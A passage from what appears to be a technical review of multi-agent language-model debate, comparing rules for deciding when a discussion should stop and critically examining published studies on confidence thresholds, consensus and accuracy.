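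The instructions probably matter too. Vamosi and Forkert's second model had to look for flaws, and Yang and colleagues' agents had to consider an argument against their answer before giving a new score. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters became less overconfident when the prompt asked for something similar. Most agents in the less successful discussions were asked only to reconsider or to evaluate what the others had written.

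But neither of the two favorable studies included solitary revision, in which a model reconsiders its answer without other agents. Solitary revision accounted for much of the change in GPT-4o's answers and most of the new agreement among Shu's judges. It might also have corrected some of the 577 confident mistakes, or improved GPT-3.5's calibration, with much less computation.

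## Rules for ending a discussion

Every discussion needs a stopping rule, even if it is only a limit on rounds. The rule determines how much compute the discussion uses and, if the agents are still changing their answers, which answer the system returns.

### Eight rules on one discussion

Suppose $N$ agents take part. In round $r$, agent $i$ gives the answer $a_i^{(r)}$ with confidence $p_i^{(r)}$. When the rule fires, the system returns the most common answer. These are the usual rules:

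- Fixed length: stop after a set number of rounds. This measures nothing about the question or the agents.
- Unanimity, as in ReConcile: stop when all $N$ answers are the same.
- Majority: stop when more than $N/2$ agents give the same answer. *ARLArena* (2026) uses an odd number of agents to prevent ties, but five agents can still split 2–2–1.
- Average confidence: stop when $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^{(r)} \ge \tau$. This measures how sure the agents are, whether or not they agree.
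- Every agent confident: stop when the lowest $p_i^{(r)}$ is at least $\tau$. One doubtful agent can keep the discussion going.
- Low spread: stop when the entropy $H = -\sum_a q_a \log_2 q_a$ is below a cut-off, where $q_a$ is the share of agents that give answer $a$. Entropy is zero when all agents agree and rises as they scatter over more answers.
- Stability: stop when $a_i^{(r)} = a_i^{(r-1)}$ for every agent. This measures whether the discussion is still changing any answers, so it can't fire in round 0.
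- Sequential test: score each round for how well the agents agree, add up the evidence, and stop when the total is large enough in either direction.

Every rule except the first also needs a round limit in case its condition is never met. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) keeps the discussion at a fixed length, then uses a method with a statistical guarantee to determine whether to act on an answer or leave the decision to a person.

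In an invented example, five agents discuss a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C. In round 2, agent 5 adds a calculation that the others can check, and three of them then switch to C. The last row gives an outside judge's score for agreement, which only the sequential test uses.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A (0.95) | A (0.85) | A (0.85) | C (0.90) |
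| Agent 2 | A (0.90) | B (0.80) | B (0.85) | C (0.85) |
| Agent 3 | B (0.80) | B (0.90) | B (0.90) | B (0.80) |
| Agent 4 | D (0.70) | B (0.75) | B (0.85) | C (0.85) |
| Agent 5 | C (0.75) | C (0.65) | C (0.80) | C (0.95) |
| Average confidence | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | 1.92 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| Judge's score | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.80 and an entropy cut-off of 1, the rules give three different answers.

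| Rule | Stops after | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Round 0 | A |
| Majority | Round 1 | B |
| Fixed length (two rounds of discussion) | Round 2 | B |
| Every agent confident | Round 2 | B |
| Stability | Round 2 | B |
| Low spread | Round 3 | C |
| Sequential test | Round 3 | C |
| Unanimity | Not by round 3 | C, if the limit is three rounds |

The average-confidence rule ends the discussion while the agents are spread over all four options. The stability rule ends it in round 2 because no agent has changed its answer. However, agent 5 has changed its reasons, and these change the outcome in round 3 if the discussion continues. Stopping later works better in this example only because the agent with the correct answer is persuasive. If a persuasive agent had a wrong answer instead, stopping earlier could work better.

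Unanimous agents always form a majority, so in any discussion the majority rule never stops later than the unanimity rule. If every agent's confidence passes a threshold, the average does too, so the average-confidence rule never stops later than the rule that requires every agent to pass the same threshold.

### Stopping on average confidence

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) uses average self-reported confidence to decide when to end discussions about creative work, such as plans for solving a practical problem with household objects. Three agents study the problem, the proposed solution and the criterion, for example whether the solution is safe. After each round, all three report how confident they are in their judgment. The discussion ends if the average is above 0.5; otherwise, they have a second and final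 round. Once the discussion ends, the most confident agent gives a yes/no verdict, so the system never checks whether the three agree.

Tan and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and 0.5 gave the highest accuracy. They suggest that 0.5 is a natural dividing line for a yes/no decision. But an agent that is less than 50 percent sure of a yes/no verdict should reverse it, so confidence in such a verdict should hardly ever fall below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would then end almost every discussion after the first round. If so, the lower accuracy at higher thresholds would mean that the second round introduced more errors than it corrected.

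With GPT-4o, the system matched the majority verdict of five human annotators 84.7 percent of the time on 50 household-object solutions, compared with 76.7 percent for ChatEval, an earlier discussion method. It also used 64 percent fewer tokens per solution than ChatEval, about 27,600 compared with 75,600. About nine-tenths of that reduction was in text the agents read. Tan and colleagues credit both early stopping and having agents look up only the most relevant earlier remarks instead of rereading the whole discussion. The token counts don't separate these two effects, so they can't show how much of the reduction came from the confidence threshold.

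### Checking confidence before any discussion

A system can avoid more model calls by applying the threshold to a single agent's first answer, because it then needs only one call when that answer is confident. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) does this with three agents. If the first agent's confidence is above the threshold, its answer is final. Otherwise the other two agents also answer, and all three revise once after reading one another's responses and confidence scores. A full discussion therefore takes six calls.

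For models that expose token probabilities, Eo and colleagues calculate the confidence score by averaging the probability of every token in the response, including the reasoning. They use self-reported confidence only for models that don't, presumably GPT-4o mini here. The table shows percentage accuracy on 229 StrategyQA questions, with a majority vote after any discussion.

| Model | One agent | Discussing every question (6 calls) | Discussing only when unsure | Average calls when unsure only |
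|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70.7 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 2.53 |
| Ministral 8B | 67.7 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 1.92 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 2.64 |

The savings are large and the accuracy is about the same, but the selective method can't account for all of the gains. With Llama-3.3 70B, an average of 1.07 calls per question means that the agents discussed only about three of the 229 questions. Discussing three questions can raise accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but the table shows a gain of 2.2 points over one agent. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt for the first answer.

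The threshold affects the number of calls more than it affects accuracy. With Llama-3.1 8B, lowering it by 0.1 reduced the average to 1.20 calls and accuracy to 69.9 percent. Raising it by 0.1 increased them to 3.53 calls and 71.6 percent, an accuracy difference of only four questions between the two settings. Eo and colleagues chose the threshold with a formula that rewards both accuracy and skipped discussions, and the values they give for the formula match the test accuracies. They therefore seem to have tuned the threshold on the test questions, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new ones.

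Averaging over a whole response can also hide doubt about the answer. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the answer token has 0.40, the average is still 0.987. LASE, the method in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by using only the tokens of the final answer. It does not use self-reported confidence. It treats an answer as uncertain if its lowest token probability is below one threshold or its highest token entropy is above another.

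A confident first answer is final. If the first answer is uncertain, a second agent criticizes the solution and the first agent revises it. If the revised answer is still uncertain, another agent offers hints, and after that a further agent can act as an expert. The system checks the token probabilities again after each revision, so the same test determines both whether a discussion starts and when it ends.

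Yoa and colleagues compared LASE with a vote over seven answers and with a two-round discussion among three agents. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and, in brackets, the number of tokens per problem in thousands.

| Model | One agent | Vote | Discussion | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (0.7) | 86.4% (5.2) | 74.8% (11.8) | 87.2% (1.1) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73.0% (1.0) | 73.8% (7.3) | 73.8% (16.1) | 74.2% (1.8) |
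| Llama-3-8B | 25.7% (0.6) | 31.8% (4.0) | 24.1% (8.8) | 32.9% (2.8) |

LASE was the most accurate method with all three models, and with the first two it used far fewer tokens than voting or discussion. The saving was smaller with Llama-3-8B, because a weaker model is uncertain more often. A system that uses few tokens on easy questions may therefore use many more on hard ones.

With GPT-4.1 mini, raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 increased the share of problems that went to discussion from 21 to 43 percent. Accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.1 percent, and token use rose from 1,800 to 3,100. Perhaps most of the additional problems already had the right answer, or the discussion couldn't correct them. High token probability was informative but didn't guarantee a correct answer. Across 2,000 answers from Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, those with a minimum probability of at least 0.99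 were right 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for those below 0.50.

With closed models that don't return token probabilities, both methods would have to use self-reports, with a newly chosen and tested threshold.

### Waiting for the answers to settle

Stability rules end a discussion when votes stop changing, so they don't need confidence scores. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), twelve agents act as a jury, and deliberation ends after three consecutive voting rounds (36 turns) without a changed vote. GPT-4o juries stopped after an average of 44 to 64 turns, depending on the instructions, so they spent more than half of their turns confirming that votes had stopped changing. If the votes stop changing before the jury agrees, the result is a hung jury.

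In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) have agents judge other models' responses and look for stability across a whole set of questions.

1. After each round, count how many of the $k$ judges are right on each question.
2. Fit a statistical distribution to these counts. Hu and colleagues use a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, which can have one peak where most judges are right and another where most are wrong.
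3. Compare the fitted distribution with the one from the previous round. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative curves, $D = \max_x \lvert F_r(x) - F_{r-1}(x)\rvert$.
4. Stop when $D$ is small enough.

As defined, this rule doesn't identify when a single question is finished. It finds the number of rounds after which results across the whole set of questions stop improving or getting worse. If discussion corrects the answer to one question and makes the answer to another wrong, the distribution can stay the same even though both answers changed. The first step also needs the correct answers, so the natural use is to choose a fixed number of rounds on labelled questions and apply it to new ones. Hu and colleagues report higher accuracy than majority voting on several benchmarks, with less computation than running every round.

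### A sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is a standard statistical method for deciding when there is enough evidence. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies it to discussions. After each round, a separate model reads the agents' positions and gives a score $s_r$ between 0 and 1 for how closely they agree, without using the agents' own confidence.

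The test compares two hypotheses. Under $H_0$ the agents have not converged, and under $H_1$ they have. Each hypothesis comes with a probability distribution for the score, $f_0$ or $f_1$, fitted to earlier discussions. After $R$ rounds the accumulated evidence is

$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

A score that is more common among converged groups raises the total, and one that is more common among divided groups lowers it. The discussion ends with a consensus if $\Lambda_R$ reaches the upper boundary $A$, and without one if it falls to the lower boundary $B$:

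$$A = \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of declaring a consensus when there is none, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing a real one. With both at 5 percent, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94, or odds of 19 to 1 either way. The discussion continues between these boundaries, up to a limit of eight rounds. Ending at the lower boundary is a little odd, since Morandi describes $H_0$ as the case in which another round is justified. Stopping there is meant to let someone escalate the question or give it to a stronger model.

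The invented discussion can be scored using the distributions in Morandi's worked example, where the average score is 0.67 for converged groups and 0.37 for divided ones. The judge's scores of 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80 add −1.34, 0.90, 0.90 and 3.69 to the running total. The total is 0.46 after round 2 and crosses the upper boundary after round 3, when it reaches 4.15.

Adding the logarithms assumes that the scores are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. They aren't independent in a discussion, because agents tend to repeat themselves. A score of 0.65 contributes 1.50, which isn't enough to stop. If the agents then repeat themselves and get 0.65 again, the total reaches 2.99 and the discussion ends, although the second round added nothing new.

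The test then loses its guaranteed error rates. Morandi simulated scores with different correlations between successive rounds. The rate of false consensus was 1.5 percent with no correlation, 4.4 percent with a correlation of 0.41 and 6.5 percent with a correlation of 0.6, so only the last exceeded the 5 percent target. If the score never changed, the same distributions would produce false consensus in about 12 percent of divided groups.

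Morandi also simulated simpler rules. Stopping when the score reached 0.85 took 6.8 rounds on average and identified the true hypothesis 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 rounds and 98.3 percent for the sequential test. But 0.85 is a poor threshold when converged groups average only 0.67. With the same distributions, a threshold of 0.52 on the first score alone would be right about 83 percent of the time. Stopping when the score changed little between rounds was no better than chance. This result was inevitable because the simulated scores were random and independent, so they never stabilized.

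The real test used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude also served as the judge. Morandi attempted 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer each, majority vote | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test used 3.7 times fewer calls than five rounds of discussion. On nearly every question it stopped after four calls (three answers and one judge's score), before the agents had read one another's work. The plain vote used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate. On MMLU, the test ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5 percent of questions and used twice as many calls as five rounds. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant.

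For these runs Morandi changed the hypotheses, fitting $f_1$ to discussions that ended with the right answer and $f_0$ to those that ended with a wrong one. On MMLU the judge's scores averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones, so they gave almost no evidence of which answers were right. Morandi reasonably treats the failure to stop as a useful warning that the score is uninformative. The fit was also fragile because it used only 40 questions per benchmark. At 99 percent accuracy, 40 GSM8K questions should include fewer than one wrong answer, so $f_0$ must have been fitted to very few discussions.

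### The rules compared on the same discussions

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of these rules because it applies several of them to the same discussions. Groups of three, five or seven agents discussed 100 questions from each of four datasets for up to five rounds. The agents spoke in turn, so even in the first round most of them had read another agent's answer before giving their own.

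The table averages their results over the three group sizes and over groups made up of Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-5 mini. The multiple-choice questions come from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and the yes/no questions from StrategyQA and a set of legal contracts. Token counts are the number of tokens the models wrote per question.

| Rule | Multiple-choice accuracy | Tokens | Yes/no accuracy | Tokens |
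|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no discussion | 62.6% | 463 | 70.6% | 370 |
| Majority | 65.1% | 2,134 | 70.0% | 1,424 |
| Unanimity | 65.1% | 2,722 | 69.7% | 1,936 |
| Low spread | 65.6% | 1,852 | 69.7% | 1,485 |
| All five rounds, answer chosen by confidence | 64.6% | 7,114 | 69.7% | 6,574 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 67.0% | 2,737 | 70.1% | 2,342 |

Without the judge, the discussion rules are within a point of one another in accuracy, but the rule that uses the most tokens uses about four times as many as the one that uses the fewest. Running all five rounds did not improve accuracy. On yes/no questions, a single agent did at least as well as any group and used about a quarter as many tokens as the discussion that used the fewest.

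None of these rules ends a discussion when confidence reaches a threshold. In the fifth row, the agents rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the system picks the answer with the highest average rating over all agents and rounds, but it never stops early. In this comparison, confidence was no better than counting answers for choosing the result, but it wasn't tested as a rule for stopping.

The low-spread rule saves tokens on multiple-choice questions because of how Bilgin and colleagues set its cut-off, $\theta = H_{\max}(1 - e^{-0.14n})$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy. $H_{\max}$ grows with the number of options, so the rule is strict with few options and very loose with many. With five agents and two options, $\theta$ is 0.50, and only a unanimous vote meets the cut-off. With four options, $\theta$ is 1.01, so a 3–2 split is enough. With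 the ten options of MMLU-Pro, it is 1.67, and the discussion can end on a 2–2–1 split, when no answer has a majority.

The judge's advantage may also partly reflect the choice of model, since GPT-5 mini, which scored the agents' arguments, is much stronger than the other three models. With groups of Phi-4-mini agents, it raised MMLU accuracy from about 60 percent under the majority rule to 68 percent. Alone, GPT-5 mini answered 90.8 percent of the same questions correctly, using 550 tokens per question.

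## How stopping early makes a wrong answer final

When a stopping rule ends the discussion on a wrong answer, that answer becomes final. This lowers accuracy only if the agents would have corrected the mistake with more discussion, and the fourth premise behind a threshold is that they wouldn't have. A wrong answer can satisfy the rule because an agent was sure of it from the start, because the discussion produced the agreement or confidence that triggered the rule, or because the system checked so often that the answer eventually passed.

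### Confident before anyone objects

A system that accepts a confident first answer never shows it to another agent, so no other agent can correct it if it is wrong. Yoa and colleagues found that even among the answers with the highest token probabilities, about one in seven was wrong. A rule that ends discussion only when all the agents agree also makes a wrong answer final if they all start with the same mistake.

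Yoa and colleagues prove a guarantee for their system, but it doesn't cover these errors. Let $u$ be the share of questions on which the first agent is unsure, $\rho$ the chance that a helper then gives it a useful correct response, and $\delta$ the amount by which such a response raises its chance of being right. If unhelpful responses do no harm on average, then

$$\text{accuracy of the system} \ge \text{accuracy of the first agent alone} + u\rho\delta.$$

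With $u = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the system is guaranteed to gain at least three points over one agent working alone. That agent would give the same confident answers, including the wrong ones, so the guarantee doesn't establish how many of those mistakes a discussion would have caught. In all six of the paper's mathematics comparisons, the system beat a baseline that discussed every problem, by 0.2 to 12.4 points. But the baseline used a different discussion format, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stopping.

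Skipping discussion can leave many wrong answers uncorrected. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) describes agents that turn written problems into mathematical optimization models. On a benchmark of complex problems, one round of discussion raised accuracy from 54.1 to 79.3 percent. A rule that accepted every first answer would have missed the whole 25-point gain, and a rule that accepted only confident first answers would have missed part of it.

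Still, most wrong agreement seems to form during discussion. When the discussions in *From Debate to Decision* ended, the agents were unanimous and wrong on 586 of 4,158 questions. They had agreed from the start on only 117 of these. The other 469 make up 23.9 percent of all the questions on which the agents first disagreed.

### Agreement that the discussion creates

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much discussion increases agreement on wrong answers. Three copies of a small open model answered each question and then discussed it for three rounds. In the control, the copies revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The table shows differences in percentage points on questions with a fixed set of options and a known answer.

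| Model | Majority accuracy, discussion minus a vote on first answers | Unanimous wrong answers, discussion minus solitary revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 (not significant) | +7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

Discussion made the answers slightly better, but it also made more of the wrong ones unanimous. Someone who used unanimity as a sign of reliability would have noticed only the increase in agreement.

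The effect grew when discussions ran for twelve rounds. The copies ended up unanimous on 94 to 99 percent of the questions where their first answers differed, compared with about 36 percent when they worked alone. By the formula for the effective number of agents, three copies that had talked were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three that hadn't. When nearly every group is unanimous, unanimity is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

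When two of three copies agreed at first and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, forcing a choice right after the agent had read the other responses and before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen, 65.4 percent of these forced choices already matched the new answer, compared with 22.3 percent when Qwen changed its answer while revising alone. The figures were 52.4 and 35.4 percent for Llama, and 48.5 and 12.6 percent for Gemma. An agent's written argument for its new answer may therefore come after the decision, which would make the argument weaker evidence that the agent checked anything. In a separate test with Qwen, however, the other agents' reasoning accounted for 69 percent of their influence and their bare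 answers for the rest, so Qwen wasn't simply counting votes.

Morandi expects the sequential test to fail both when models quickly and confidently agree on a wrong answer and when they slowly drift towards one, because the test only determines when to stop. The suggested remedy for fast agreement is a stronger judge that would also assess whether the agreed answer is defensible.

### More checks, more chances to pass

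A rule that checks after every round gives a wrong answer several chances to pass. If the chance is 10 percent at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of passing at least one of four is

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344,$$

or 34 percent. Right answers get the same extra chances, but most of them will have passed already. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 answers are right and 300 are wrong, and no agent ever changes its answer. At each check, 60 percent of the remaining right answers and 10 percent of the remaining wrong ones pass.

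| Check | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy of these stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 420 | 30 | 93% |
| Second | 168 | 27 | 86% |
| Third | 67 | 24 | 73% |
| Fourth | 27 | 22 | 55% |
| All four | 682 | 103 | 87% |

The threshold is the same in every row, but answers accepted at the fourth check are right only slightly more than half the time. Using the 93 percent from the first check as the system's overall accuracy would greatly overstate how reliable the later stops are.

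Real checks aren't independent. If every agent repeated its earlier confidence exactly, the share of wrong answers that pass would stay at 10 percent. If discussion raises confidence in wrong answers, that share can exceed 34 percent. A designer who wants at most 10 percent of wrong answers to pass over four checks can allow 2.5 percent at each, whether or not the checks are independent.

Later stops were also less accurate in *From Debate to Decision*. One of its rules stops the debate when a statistical method leaves only one plausible option. On a set of logic questions, 91.0 percent of the answers this rule settled in round 0 were correct, compared with 89.1 percent in round 1 and about 81 percent in rounds 2 and 3.

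### When a stop costs accuracy

Suppose agents have answered 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. The stopping rule ends discussion on 63 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy at the stop is 63/87, or 72 percent. Whether it is a bad rule depends on how another round would have changed those 87 answers.

| Wrong answers that another round corrects | Right answers that it spoils | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Cost of stopping |
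|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 7% | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 7% | 9.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

In the first row, stopping saves a round of computation and loses almost no correct answers, while in the second it loses about five. Accuracy at the stop is 72 percent in both rows, so we can't distinguish the two cases from that number alone.

In general, if the rule fires on $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers, and continuing would correct a share $k$ of the wrong ones and spoil a share $s$ of the right ones, then

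$$\text{cost of stopping} = kW - sR.$$

Stopping lowers accuracy when $k/s$ is greater than $R/W$, the ratio of right to wrong answers at the stop. Here that ratio is 63 to 24, or about 2.6, so continuing raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 2.6 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. With a more selective rule that stops on 63 right answers and only 3 wrong ones, $k/s$ would have to exceed 21. Even if another round then corrected 40 percent of the wrong answers, it would fix about one answer and spoil four.

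The comparison can change if the discussion would have continued for many rounds. If the same rates applied in every round, accuracy would move towards $k/(k+s)$. With $k$ at 19 percent and $s$ at 7 percent, that is 73 percent, so further rounds would make almost no difference. With $k$ at 40 percent and $s$ still at 7 percent, it is 85 percent, and the number of correct answers lost by stopping would grow from five to eleven.

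The rates of 19 and 7 percent are close to those for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard in *The Cost of Consensus*. With Ministral's rates on the same benchmark, stopping would save about 42 answers. But these rates describe individual agents on all questions, while a stopping rule applies only to questions where agents are confident or agree. Answers to those questions are probably less likely to change in either direction. Judging a threshold therefore requires letting some discussions continue past the stopping point to see how their answers change.

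### What happened in 3,211 failed discussions

Priya Pitre and colleagues studied failure on a larger scale in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 discussions on eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, exam questions, programming and questions that need facts from several documents. Most groups had three, five or seven agents, built on open models of very different sizes. In most tasks other than programming, the agents exchanged answers, explanations and confidence scores for up to five rounds, stopping early if they agreed. Of the 3,543 discussions that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round.

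The researchers used language models to sort the failed discussions into categories by what went wrong, and a discussion could belong to several. Premature consensus, in which agents agree too early or follow the majority without checking the answer independently, appeared in 59.6 percent of the 3,211 failures. To see whether the same problems occur in successful discussions, Pitre and colleagues compared 500 successes from the six non-programming datasets with the 2,277 failures from those datasets.

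| Problem | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 60% | 8% |
| Errors of reasoning or understanding | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 38% | 39% |

On these figures, agents made reasoning mistakes equally often in failed and successful discussions, but in the failed ones they agreed too soon and didn't recover. However, the two groups were labelled by different procedures. The instructions for labelling the failures were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the model that labelled the successes wasn't told how the discussions had ended. Knowing that an answer was wrong makes it easier to call the agreement premature.

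Another part of the study suggests that this matters a great deal. Pitre and colleagues took 152 questions, each with one successful and one failed discussion, and had a model label all 304 discussions without knowing the outcomes. The model labeled 134 discussions as having premature consensus, split nearly evenly between successful and failed ones. Pairing the discussions by question also removes differences in difficulty, which could explain part of the change. Even so, the gap between 71 and 20 percent is weak evidence that premature consensus causes failure. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic labels, but they checked only failed discussions.

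The comparisons that don't depend on these labels are more convincing. Letting agents retrieve evidence reduced their failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on the same set of questions, all of which needed facts from several documents. Going from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures, and neither did assigning roles or adding a supervisor. If no agent has the necessary fact, another round of discussion can't supply it, so stopping may be no worse than continuing to talk but much worse than searching.

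The confidence scores are also a direct measurement, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from first to last round | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Rise after an agent changed its answer | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Average in the last round | 93.1 | 89.3 |

Subtracting the rise from the final average gives a starting confidence of about 87.6 for the discussions that ended right and 78.9 for those that ended wrong, so the gap shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8. Confidence had more room to rise in the discussions that ended wrong, and some of their agents may have started out right, but the smaller gap would still have made the two groups much harder to separate with a threshold in the last round. Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, whether or not the group ended up right. Pitre and colleagues advise against using self-reported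 confidence alone to decide when to stop.

Their data on majorities show that stopping early can lose correct answers on some tasks and save them on others. On exam questions, groups whose first majority was wrong ended with the right answer 29 percent of the time, and groups whose first majority was right lost it 3 percent of the time. On ethics questions, the figures were 11 and 17 percent. At these rates, stopping in the earlier example with 63 right and 24 wrong answers would lose about five correct answers on exam questions and save about eight on ethics questions. The rates include discussions that ended at once, before any answer could change, so they probably understate the effect of talking.

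Discussions that ended with agreement in the first round were right 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.4 percent for longer ones, and produced only about 11 percent of all wrong answers. Pitre and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to easier questions. Independence may also matter, because agents that agree in the first round have not yet read one another's work.

### Stopping one model in the middle of its reasoning

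It is easier to find out what would have happened after a stop when only one model is involved. A common way to save money on a reasoning model is to ask it for its current answer at intervals and stop when the answers match. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) let each run finish, then went back to every 64th token of the saved text and had the model answer from that point. This left the original reasoning unchanged, so they knew how every run would have ended.

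The main example ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model three times on each of 500 mathematics problems. The rule was to stop at the first three matching answers in a row, provided that none came with a hedging word such as "wait" or "but". Of the 1,500 runs, 1,477 met this condition, and the answer at that point was right 50.5 percent of the time. When the same runs continued to the end, 90.7 percent were right.

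The repeated answer was often a placeholder. In one run, the model gave the cosine of an angle as 0 in 27 consecutive checks, then worked out the correct value of −24/25. In another, it repeatedly answered "D" to a question that had no lettered options. Each check forces the model to give an answer, and it can give the same one every time before it has finished reasoning.

Mo and colleagues tested this by asking the model for its answer with two different prompts at the same point in a run. The two answers differed 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of a run, but only 16 percent of the time in the final third. Two annotators also examined 134 cases from a smaller trial in which the answers matched but were wrong. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only about a quarter of them. In most of the others it had not yet reached an answer, and the rest were artifacts of the answer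 format.

Matching answers at the end of a run were much more reliable than the first match. Of the 186 runs where every answer matched, 97.8 percent were right. When the last five answers matched, 90.4 percent were right. A rule that acts on the first match can be triggered by a temporary answer that lasts only three checks, while an answer at the end is one the model still gives after all its later reasoning. In 736 of the 1,500 runs, the model gave matching answers at some point but later changed its answer, and 84 percent of those runs ended correctly.

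The 90.4 percent accuracy for the last five answers is no higher than that of finished runs in general. The gain over the first match therefore comes mostly from finishing the reasoning, and agreement among those last answers adds little.

Requiring a longer match before stopping helped, but it gave up most of the token savings. Across two models and three benchmarks, a rule that required twelve matching answers saved 32 percent of the tokens. In runs that finished within the token limit, it would have stopped the model 2,045 times, and in 216 of these cases the model later changed its answer. Continuing corrected 155 wrong answers, made 16 right ones wrong, and replaced 45 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Stopping early would therefore have lost a net 139 correct answers, or about 7 percent of the stops. Requiring 24 matching answers reduced the share of stops where the model later changed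 its answer from 10.6 to 7.0 percent, but the token savings fell to 13 percent.

The researchers tried 3,520 versions of the rule. None met even the least demanding of the three standards they had set in advance for accuracy and savings. Checking less often reduced the loss of accuracy, as expected if each check is another chance to stop on a wrong answer, but it also removed most of the savings.

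The DEER method, which uses a confidence threshold, did pass. It waits for a natural break in the reasoning, has the model try an answer, and stops if the model's confidence is high enough. It saved 28.2 percent of the tokens and lost only 0.33 points of accuracy. The study is evidence against stopping on repeated agreement, but it is rather encouraging about confidence thresholds when the confidence score is good and the system checks it at the right moments.

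The parallel with discussion is also incomplete. Agents in a discussion normally finish their reasoning before they answer, so placeholders should be rarer and a loss of 40 points would be surprising. Their first answers also come from separate attempts, while one model's successive answers all build on the same text. But after a few rounds of reading one another's work, agents share much of their text too, and their continued agreement becomes more like one model repeating its own answer.

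### When another round does harm

Continuing a discussion can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents that kept their correct answers through the first round were also more likely to give them up after the second. A system that stopped before then would have kept more right answers.

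Agents can also abandon correct answers without copying one another. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), three copies of each model discussed factual questions. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell to 30 percent in the second round and was 44 percent in the third. Of 648 agents that had been right in the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no other agent had given, and only two adopted another agent's answer. The cause is unknown. Testing a threshold only on the first round would not reveal a drop like this.

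*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated with more rounds, and fell slightly on one mathematics benchmark. In a pilot with 50 graduate science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy and agreement both rose until the fourth round and then flattened, so stopping after the first round would have produced less accurate answers.

Correct answers can also be very stable. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. If continuing makes only 3 percent of right answers wrong, then in the example with 63 right and 24 wrong answers, it has to correct 8 percent of the wrong ones to be worthwhile. Groups rarely overturned a wrong consensus in these puzzles, but doing so was the change most strongly associated with better final accuracy.

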